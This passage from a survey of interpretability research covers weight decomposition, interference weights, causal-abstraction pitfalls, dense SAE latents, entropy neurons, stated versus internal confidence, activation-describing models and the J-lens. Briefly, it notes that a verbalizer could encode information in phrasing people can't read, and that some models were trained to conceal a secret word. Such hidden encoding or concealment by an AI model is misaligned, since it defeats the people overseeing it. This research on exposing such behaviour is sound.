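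The pieces also have no threshold, which limits how far they can split. In the coloured-shapes example with a separate direction for each colour and shape, the activation for a blue square equals "blue circle" plus "red square" minus "red circle". Any piece that gives zero for those three objects also gives zero for blue squares, so no piece can respond only to blue squares, whereas an SAE latent can. Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting in VPD than in transcoders.

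This doesn't guarantee that the pieces match the model's features. In the two-dimensional version of the example, colour is on one axis, shape is on the other and red square is at $(1, 1)$. If one matrix reads both axes, VPD could use a piece for each axis, and every object would need both pieces. It could instead use one piece that reads along $(1, 1)$ and another that reads along $(1, -1)$, so that every object would need only one. The objective favours the second option. One piece then handles red squares with positive readings and blue circles with negative ones. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces served two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of the reading.

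VPD split 24 matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, of which a typical token needed 205. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 with random removals, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important pieces kept. Even the increase to 2.94 is substantial, because the original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training.

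Worst-case removals did more damage. The divergence between the model's original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most harmful combination, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but this result means that many supposedly unimportant pieces matter in some combinations.

With the usual training objectives, VPD used fewer active units than transcoders to reach the same loss. This advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained with the same objective, although VPD still performed better than the others when the test differed from its training. Many pieces were interpretable, including some that spanned several attention heads. The researchers also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand. These are promising results for a small model. Bushnaq and colleagues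 consider pieces that meet all their criteria strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, if one accepts that real networks have such mechanisms.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) later scaled the approach to Qwen-3-8B. Its method decomposes the activations and weights together and ties each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes, because the weights alone allow more than one decomposition. The quality of the activation features limits how much this constraint helps, and the method has to learn those features too.

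### Connections the computation does not need

A unit can also have effects that serve no purpose. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) look at the connections between features instead of the features themselves. In the pentagon, each of the five features affects the readings of all five, making 25 connections. Reproducing the input requires only the five that connect each feature to itself. The other 20 exist because five directions have to share a plane. Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights.

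Changing one of these weights can change the output, so a purely causal standard counts them as part of the mechanism. But they don't help the network do its task, and would vanish if every feature had its own dimension. Excluding them requires a further standard for what the computation is supposed to do. Olah and colleagues consider two. One compares the observed weights with those of an ideal network without superposition. The other treats a connection as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss.

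A toy network representing 100 features in 20 dimensions was trained twice from different random starts. The useful weights were large and positive both times, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs. Longer training made the interference more structured, but only the useful weights agreed perfectly. In a more realistic toy network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so interference can't be removed simply by ignoring small weights.

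Removing connections one by one isn't practical in a large model, because a dictionary of ten million latents has up to $10^{14}$ connections between pairs. Olah and colleagues try measures that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect or how often it has an effect, and describe all their results as preliminary. The loss-based standard also depends on the text used to measure the loss, since a connection that is useless on ordinary prose might help on computer code.

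Their note also raises a problem for parameter decomposition. Suppose a network has to double two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. VPD would treat that weight as one piece, which seems reasonable here, but in other arrangements two computations share a weight only partly. Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's weights are the sum of the weights for each computation, and in those cases this needn't be true of a compressed network.

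### Several algorithms in one network

Even in a network with no interference, swaps may not single out one set of variables. For example, a network can output 1 if exactly one of its inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1 by using two neurons, $n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, and outputting $n_1 - 2n_2$. One description is that the network counts the ones and subtracts two if both inputs are on, with variables $n_1$ and $n_2$. Another is that it checks whether at least one input is on and subtracts one if both are, with variables $n_1 - n_2$ and $n_2$.

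Both descriptions match the results of every swap. Suppose both inputs are 1, and we set the variable "both are on" to 0. The counting description predicts an output of 2, and the other predicts 1. The network's output matches each prediction, because we hold the count $n_1$ fixed when testing the first description and $n_1 - n_2$ fixed when testing the second. The effect of changing a variable depends on which other variables we hold fixed, and the swaps don't determine which those should be.

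*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) finds that several circuits and several algorithms can fit the same small network. A common way to explain a network is to propose an algorithm and then search for activations that match it. The paper points out that earlier work had tried only a few hand-picked candidates from a vast space of possible algorithms. A perfect match with one of them therefore doesn't rule out the rest.

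An alignment map translates a network's activations into new coordinates, so that one can swap some of these coordinates and translate the result back. DAS uses a rotation as its map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions one can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. Roughly, if each input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can determine the input from the activation and compute what the algorithm would do. If each possible answer also has some activation that produces it, the map can translate the result back into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

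Sutter and colleagues also showed this in experiments. They trained flexible maps on language models with random weights and got 100% of swaps right on the Mary-and-John task, which these models can't do. They also found that simpler maps worked for models that had trained longer. So the simplicity of the map carries information about the network, but they see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map.

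### Which restrictions help

Researchers usually allow only linear maps. This restriction rules out maps that compute the answer themselves, and it is reasonable if the model stores its variables linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits the size of the maps, which prevents them from amplifying a faint signal.

But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can still find mechanisms that aren't there. They imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine, but that no other part of the model reads. Suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and a separate direction that sets the verb's number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" is then at $(-2, -1)$ and "The woman next to the counter" is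 at $(2, -1)$. Replacing the first sentence's component along $(0.707, 0.707)$ with the second's moves the first sentence to $(0, 1)$. The model then continues it with "are", which makes it look as if gender controls the verb.

Here, unlike in the copying network, the model constantly uses the direction that drives the output. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, DAS found such "parasite features" with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. An accurate swap is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a causal explanation, even when the map is linear.

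A stricter approach also specifies where each variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under matching interventions does not determine which part of the network represents which variable. A constructive abstraction specifies this by assigning each variable its own block of the network, with no overlap. If the blocks in the two-neuron network are single neurons, only the counting description qualifies, because both variables of the other description use $n_2$. This approach works where the architecture provides axes, which is also an advantage of neuron circuits. In the residual stream, researchers have to choose the blocks themselves.

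Other restrictions concern the evidence. Wu and colleagues require a direction to work on prompts unlike those used to find it. This would rule out a direction that only encodes a memorised answer, but not a parasite feature that works for every man and woman.

To catch that, researchers have to trace how the model normally writes and reads the direction. Makelov and colleagues did so for their direction in GPT-2's residual stream. The heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention from one name to the other. This is good evidence that the model uses the name-order signal there, but it doesn't determine the signal's exact direction, because the two vectors are still 39 degrees apart.

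## Features that track position, formatting and confidence

GPT-2's name-order signal affects which name the model writes, but the model never writes anything like "the repeated name came second". Language models have many features of this kind, which track where a token is, how the text is laid out or how certain a prediction should be. A complete set of features would have to include them. Researchers often say that a model cannot verbalize such features, but this can mean three things:

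1. The direction doesn't raise the score of any related word.
2. The model doesn't report the content when someone asks for it.
3. People have no word for the content.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on passages with a fixed line width. The researchers looked for numbers with the J-lens, a set of directions that each raise the score of one vocabulary token on average over many contexts. When Claude continued a passage, it broke the line in about the right place, but no number reached the lens's top three. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties along these directions didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the character count instead, Claude answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". Claude can therefore report the count, but the form of the count that controls line breaks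 doesn't raise the score of any number.

A writer's native language is also easy to name, but Qwen3-8B is bad at reporting it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by speakers of nine languages and other texts with hidden attributes. For almost all 32 ways of asking, the model identified these attributes more accurately from written descriptions of its own activations than from the texts themselves.

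Other directions raise the scores of related words, but no fixed word describes them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering toward one latent of such a pair often made the model write about the matching topic. For the pairs that steered best, a language model tried to match the results to topics from the same text, and only 2% to 5% were unclear, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The model may reassign the meaning of these latents in each text, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they represent a general property nobody has recognised.

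### Latents that are active much of the time

Many of these features appear in SAEs as dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers have treated them as mistakes and added penalties to remove them. Sun and colleagues found six classes in Gemma 2 2B:

| Class | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
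| Context-binding | Whichever idea is current in this particular text |
| Nullspace | Parts of the activation that the unembedding barely reads |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| PCA | The direction along which activations vary most |

To check whether dense latents are a product of SAE training, researchers removed the subspace that these latents span from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. If training produced them regardless of the data, they should have reappeared in other directions. When the researchers instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Training for longer also didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

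This is good evidence that the activations contain signals that are present most of the time, but showing that the model uses them requires interventions such as the steering experiment. The evidence is also stronger for the subspace than for the individual directions, because dense latents are active together so often that an SAE can rebuild the same activations with different axes, as in the earlier example of a feature that is always active. Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction, and many of these pairs are probably one feature that can take positive or negative values.

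Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Position

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token vector, so its residual stream contains position from the start. Most newer models use rotary embeddings. *Curved Inference* (2025) explains that these add nothing to the stream and supply position inside attention. Before an attention head compares two tokens, it rotates each token's vector by an angle proportional to the token's position. For tokens at positions $i$ and $j$, the rotations therefore affect the dot product only through the difference $i - j$.

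Gemma 2 2B uses rotary embeddings, which don't add position to the residual stream, but Sun and colleagues still found position latents there. The model must therefore compute position itself. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that one layer is enough to count the tokens since some boundary. One head attends equally to every token so far and reads 1 from the first token and 0 from the others, so at the tenth token it outputs 0.1. Another head also attends equally, but reads 1 from every token after the boundary and 0 from the rest. If four tokens follow the boundary, it outputs 0.4, and an MLP can recover the count of four from the two outputs.

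Trained models may track position differently. According to *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B relies partly on the first token, where massive activations also tend to appear. This token is always the same special marker, and it can attend only to itself, so its activations are identical in every text. Replacing the marker's vector before the model ran removed 40% of the absolute-position signal that the residual stream supplies near the beginning of a text, but the source of the rest is unknown.

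Sun and colleagues identified position latents by checking whether the activation's component along a latent's direction rose or fell with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. Position can help with many predictions, since a full stop, for example, is more likely after twenty words than after two.

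Attention heads can also use position to decide where to attend, and they may need several positions at once. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which each head copies from one earlier token. After two heads, the stream at one token is a sum of four token vectors and four position vectors, each in a subspace determined by the heads that copied it. A third head can read any of them. The stream can therefore contain a token's own position alongside those of the tokens it has copied from, so position needn't be a single feature.

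### Formatting and word fragments

The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the clearest example of a formatting feature. Adding extra line breaks inside a paragraph didn't reset Sun and colleagues' paragraph latents, so they seem to track where a paragraph begins and not just the line-break character. For quotation marks and nested lists, the best examples are the circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models.

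Alphabet latents mainly raise or lower the scores of tokens with the same first character. Sun and colleagues found 114 of them in the SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. One affects "RI", "rb", "getR" and many other tokens, while some are narrower and cover a prefix such as "br". Alphabet latents affect the word the model will write next, unlike the latents discussed earlier for words beginning with "a", which respond to the word it is reading. Each alphabet latent changes the scores of many words, but hardly any of these words describe what it tracks. Even a long, orderly list of the tokens that a direction promotes may therefore not show whether the model could report the feature.

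Meaningful-word latents show that a model's categories may not match the ones people usually name. No single part of speech predicted well when these latents were active, but the combined class of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did much better. Linguists call these content words, but most people have no word for them.

### How entropy neurons work

A model also has to control how strongly it commits to its best guess. It turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities with

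$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Dividing all the logits by the same number makes the probabilities more even without changing their order:

| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Halving the logits nearly doubles it here, but the top token stays the same.

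*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that adjust the model's confidence through the final normalisation step, which divides the activation by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the part of the activation that the unembedding uses has length 10, and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 17.3 that the unembedding ignores. The total length becomes $\sqrt{100 + 300} = 20$. Normalisation then divides by twice as much, so every logit halves, which lowers the model's confidence without favouring any token.

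This requires directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Their existence in GPT-2 Small is surprising, because its unembedding maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits and could use all of its input. Stolfo and colleagues nevertheless found about a dozen directions that the unembedding shrinks almost to zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions, and their weights are unusually large. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful.

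To test the mechanism, the researchers fixed individual neurons at their average values and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated this with the normalisation's divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

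Entropy neurons seem to work as a hedge against confident errors. When a passage repeats, the model can usually copy what came next the first time, so it becomes very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens. During the repeat, they kept one entropy neuron from rising above its earlier average, and the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, this neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents much larger losses when the model is confidently wrong.

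They also found token frequency neurons, which change confidence by moving the predicted token probabilities toward or away from each token's overall frequency. Unlike entropy neurons, these act directly on the logits.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this another way, by replacing GPT-2's normalisation with a linear step that can't shrink the logits when an activation gets longer. The entropy neurons stopped having any effect, and the models became overconfident. But entropy neurons don't explain every change in confidence. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes how confident models are, yet *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons before and after it.

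Some of the nullspace latents in Gemma 2 2B appear to track the same mechanism. Removing one pair changed the entropy of the predictions much more than removing random latents, and the effect shrank when Sun and colleagues held the divisor constant. Nullspace latents typically promote meaningless tokens that rarely occurred in training most strongly, rather than a word for uncertainty. In the last layer, J-lens vectors are essentially the rows of the unembedding, so a direction that the unembedding ignores has almost no component along any of them.

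### Why training produces features nobody asked to hear about

Training adds up the prediction losses $\ell_t$ at all positions. Because later tokens can attend to earlier ones, an activation at position $i$ can affect its own prediction and all later ones:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \sum_{t \ge i} \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_i} .$$

A feature is worth computing if it improves any later prediction, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) gives the example of pieces in a board game whose positions don't affect which moves are possible next. The number of characters so far in a line is similar, because it rarely helps predict the next token until the line is nearly full.

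The loss has no term for whether the model can name a feature, and naming one at the wrong moment increases the loss. Raising the logit of a wrong token by a small amount $\delta$ increases the loss by about $q\delta$, where $q$ is that token's probability. If the character count raised the logit of "forty" in the middle of every novel, predictions would get slightly worse.

Training does sometimes reward a report. Grammar exercises name parts of speech, and a model needs some route from the feature to its name to predict them well. This may explain another result from the study of Claude. When asked for the next word of a passage, Claude chose an adjective where the grammar called for one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It did appear when Claude was asked for the part of speech. The model seems to connect the feature to its name when a task requires it.

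### Stated and internal confidence

Confidence is a useful test of this account because people often write about how sure they are, and developers can train models to do the same. So we should expect models to report their confidence to some extent.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then state its confidence. Steering the activation at the line break just after the answer changed the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt worked best at layers 30 to 35. Copying the line break's activation from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. Since a token can't attend to later ones, the model must have stored some assessment of its answer before it reached the request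 to state its confidence.

This assessment reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break in one layer explained 38%. Steering at the point where the model begins its answer had no effect. So "confidence" covers at least two properties. Entropy neurons adjust how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities, while the stored assessment concerns whether the answer is right. For example, a model could rate an answer as almost certainly right while splitting its next-token probability between "NYC" and "New York".

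Models' stated confidence is often uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small circuit, and intervening on that circuit made stated confidence considerably more accurate.

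Probes can often do better than a model's stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the probabilities that a forecasting model stated. Both ranked correct forecasts above incorrect ones equally well, scoring about 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. But the probe was better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model stated with 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time. On these questions, the stated probabilities contained about as much information as the probe but were poorly calibrated. On questions from another news source, the ranking score for stated probabilities fell to 0.587.

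Other gaps can't be fixed by rescaling. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes detected when a model was working from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final output looked plausible.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's stated confidence can differ from its accuracy because the model represents the two along nearly orthogonal directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly and another predicted the confidence it would state. The cosine similarity between the two probes stayed below 0.04. The direction for stated confidence also affects the output. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along this direction moved its average stated confidence on trivia questions from 48% down to 18% or up to 88%.

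The right angle is weak evidence that the two signals are separate, since random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular too. Perpendicular probes can also give identical readings. If all activations lie along $(1, 1)$, the probes $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ always return the same number. More strikingly, the directions for accuracy and confidence, which Miao and Ungar obtained by comparing average activations, became opposed when the model had to solve a problem and rate itself in the same response, with their similarity falling from 0.26 to −0.63.

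*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that different measures of confidence share a source. Activations just before the answer predicted both stated confidence and a separately calibrated measure, and neither measure added much to what the activations explained. In the paper's interpretation, both measures partly reflect a richer internal signal. The activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones only modestly well, with a ranking score of 0.59.

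Evidence from probes doesn't establish Miao and Ungar's claim that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers train these probes on which answers were correct, so a probe may learn that answers about obscure people tend to be wrong, even if the model never uses obscurity to estimate its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues could also read confidence at positions where steering had no effect. Their evidence for the line break is stronger because changing the activation there changed the confidence the model reported.

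### Systems that describe activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to take in activation vectors and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These models matched or exceeded other interpretability methods on tests that involve finding hidden behaviour in a model.

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, produces a description without a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes Anthropic's version. One model, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation into English, and a second model, the reconstructor $R$, turns the English back into an activation. Training rewards a small error

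$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2 .$$

The English text replaces an SAE's list of active latents. Both models start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on activations paired with summaries of the preceding text, because training was unstable without this step.

An NLA that outputs "about 46 characters into the line" doesn't make the count verbalizable in the original model, because the original model's weights and the effect of its directions on its output haven't changed. The verbalizer has learned a translation, much as a probe does, but it outputs sentences. By contrast, training the original model itself to report the count would change its weights, and perhaps the features we wanted to study.

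A description of an activation may also contain the verbalizer's own reasoning. Qwen3-8B did better with descriptions of its activations than with the original essays, but the verbalizer may have worked out some of the answers itself. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses evidence that explanations can draw on the verbalizer's processing instead of the original model's. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn of a related problem, text inversion, in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). In text inversion, an oracle recovers the input text from the activation and answers from that text. Its answer could be correct about the text without showing what the model did with it.

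One way to check a description for invented content is to rebuild the activation from it. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out, the reconstruction error indicates how much of the activation the description retains. But a description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a system by Chalnev whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations. The error is also measured for the description as a whole, so a low error doesn't rule out an invented sentence.

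Training on reconstruction could even encourage the verbalizer to use a code that people can't read. Directions that the unembedding ignores can make up a large part of an activation's length, so describing them would reduce the reconstruction error. The summaries used at the start contain no words for these directions, so the verbalizer might signal them through its phrasing, which the reconstructor could learn to interpret.

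A stronger test uses facts that researchers have put into the model but that the input doesn't reveal. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Text inversion can't explain this, because the word isn't in the text.

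Researchers can also swap the activation while keeping everything else fixed. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* does this with its own method, which ranks a fixed list of candidate phrases. If the ranking stays the same after the swap, it didn't come from the activation. The same check would work for descriptions of position or confidence, which should change when researchers change the character count encoded in the activation or shift the activation along the entropy direction.

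Asking the describer how sure it is helps much less. Activation oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that their stated confidence is a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct.

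## The directions a model can put into words

A model trained to describe activations may add its own inferences. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead uses the original model to calculate which words an activation makes that model more likely to produce. Wes Gurnee and co-authors at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that the directions it finds are privileged, because the model uses them to report and to reason while most of its other processing happens elsewhere. If they are right, a model's ability to put some of its features into words distinguishes those features from the rest.

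### From an activation to a word

Suppose we add a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activation at that position and, through attention, at later ones. If $\delta$ is small, the shift is approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian.

This matrix depends on the text, so the researchers average it over 1,000 texts and over all pairs of positions in which $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later:

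$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

They then multiply the average by the unembedding $W_U$. Each row of the product $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector $v_w$ for one token $w$ in the vocabulary. The dot product $v_w \cdot h$ estimates how much the activation $h$ raises the score of token $w$, now or later, in an average context. Sorting the tokens by this estimate gives a readout, a ranked list of words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that $v_w$ is also the direction in which a small step raises the token's average score the most.

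Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. If a direction raises the score of "Rome" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the J-lens misses it, even though the direction matters in every context. For this reason, the J-lens would probably miss the Gemma 2 latents that seem to change their meaning from text to text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derives such a preference, showing that the J-lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those along which small changes grow and have a consistent effect. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) breaks the average over future outputs into predictions that cover a short horizon and a few concepts, which suggests that the average mostly reflects outputs that come soon.

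An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a middle-layer activation directly by the unembedding. This is the same as replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, so it assumes that the remaining layers leave directions unchanged. The logit lens and the J-lens agree near the output but differ in earlier layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example from layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, on a text about a boot hitting a sphere. The J-lens gave "football" a probability of 0.54 and "soccer" 0.23, while the logit lens listed fragments with probabilities near zero.

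A third method, the tuned lens, trains a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. It predicts the output better than the J-lens does, but it tends to skip the steps in between. On one question that Claude answers by way of the planet Mars, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens mostly shows "red" from layer 38 onward. (The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.)

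The J-lens needs little data. Ten texts were enough for it to beat both other lenses at finding known intermediate steps. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) likewise found that 100 texts gave nearly the same pattern across the layers of Qwen3-VL-8B as 1,000.

### Why the J-space needs a sparsity limit

The J-lens vectors are an overcomplete set, since the vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. They can span the whole stream, so "whatever J-lens vectors can express" would include everything. The researchers therefore allow only a few vectors at a time. They define the J-space as the set of sums of $k$ J-lens vectors with weights that are never negative:

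$$\mathcal{J}_k = \Big\{ \sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w \;:\; |S| = k,\ c_w \ge 0 \Big\} .$$

Each choice of $k$ tokens gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that component.

How much of an activation lies in the J-space depends on the choice of $k$. If three J-lens vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, then with $k = 1$ the J-space is three rays. An activation halfway between two of them is 60 degrees from each, so its J-space component is half as long as the activation and accounts for 25% of its squared length. With $k = 2$, the J-space is three cones that together cover the plane, so the share is 100%.

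The researchers usually set $k$ to 25 or less, a somewhat arbitrary choice by their own account. They base it on how many J-lens vectors improve the reconstruction of an activation more than random directions do. This number is close to zero in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then levels off at a median of about 25. In these later layers, from about 38 to 92, the J-space explains at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain. Some results also hold at other limits. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026), which studies how models retrieve the names of animals, tested limits of 5, 15 and 25. Its main J-space effect held at all three in the larger of two Gemma models, but not at 5 in the smaller one.

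Many J-lens vectors can together represent one category, so 25 active vectors don't necessarily represent 25 concepts, and a single vector needn't be an atomic unit. When Claude read a list of animals that began with "shark", the readout already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within a few items it contained nearly all 80 words in the family the list was drawn from, including animals Claude hadn't read yet. With unrelated words, only about six appeared at a time, and one or two at any single layer.

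Nor does the formal definition require a unique set of vectors. The researchers want to compare one candidate J-space with another, such as one that includes longer phrases. If $d_F(x)$ is the distance from an activation $x$ to the nearest point of a candidate $F$, they define the distance between two candidates as

$$\Delta(F, G) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(d_F(x) - d_G(x))^2\big]} .$$

Two candidates with no vector in common therefore count as the same if they approximate the model's activations equally well. This criterion may be too loose, since a ray along $(1, 0)$ and a ray along $(0, 1)$ are equally far from every activation along $(1, 1)$. But it means the researchers regard the J-lens vectors as an approximate description of a structure that other vectors might describe better, not as the model's own list of directions.

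### Swapping one part of a concept

To test whether this structure has a special role, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the activation's coordinates along two J-lens vectors, such as those for "soccer" and "rugby". If $V$ has these two vectors as columns and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, the coordinates are $c = V^\dagger h$ and the new activation is

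$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. In 88% of trials, the new item rose into the model's five most likely outputs.

This doesn't show that the J-space is special, because other directions that encode rugby might work equally well. So the researchers also obtained a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Before swapping, they rescaled both parts to the same size.

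The researchers ran a similar test on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude must first work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the "spider" vector for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, they averaged activations from other prompts that implied the same intermediate, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. The J-space component accounted for about 10–15% of the resulting vector's variance.

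| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer on top |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space re-entry blocked | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer. This prevented later layers from recovering the concept from the remainder and writing it back into the J-space. Most of the remainder's effect on the two-step questions had evidently depended on this process.

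### What follows from the definition

One objection is that the argument is circular. A J-lens vector is defined as the direction that most raises a word's average score, so we would expect adding it to make the model output that word.

The remainder's failure is also partly a result of how the split is made. Splitting a concept vector leaves a remainder $r$ that is nearly perpendicular to the J-lens vectors used in the split. As far as the linear approximation holds, the remainder's average effect on the score of the concept's name is $v \cdot r$, where $v$ is the J-lens vector for that name. If $v$ is among the vectors used, this effect is close to zero. Suppose the concept vector is $(1, 3)$ and $v$ points along $(1, 0)$. The J-space component $(1, 0)$ then has 10% of the squared length and all of the effect on the name. Because the split already sorts the vector by its effect on words,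 a result like 59% against 5% could happen in a model whose J-space had no other role.

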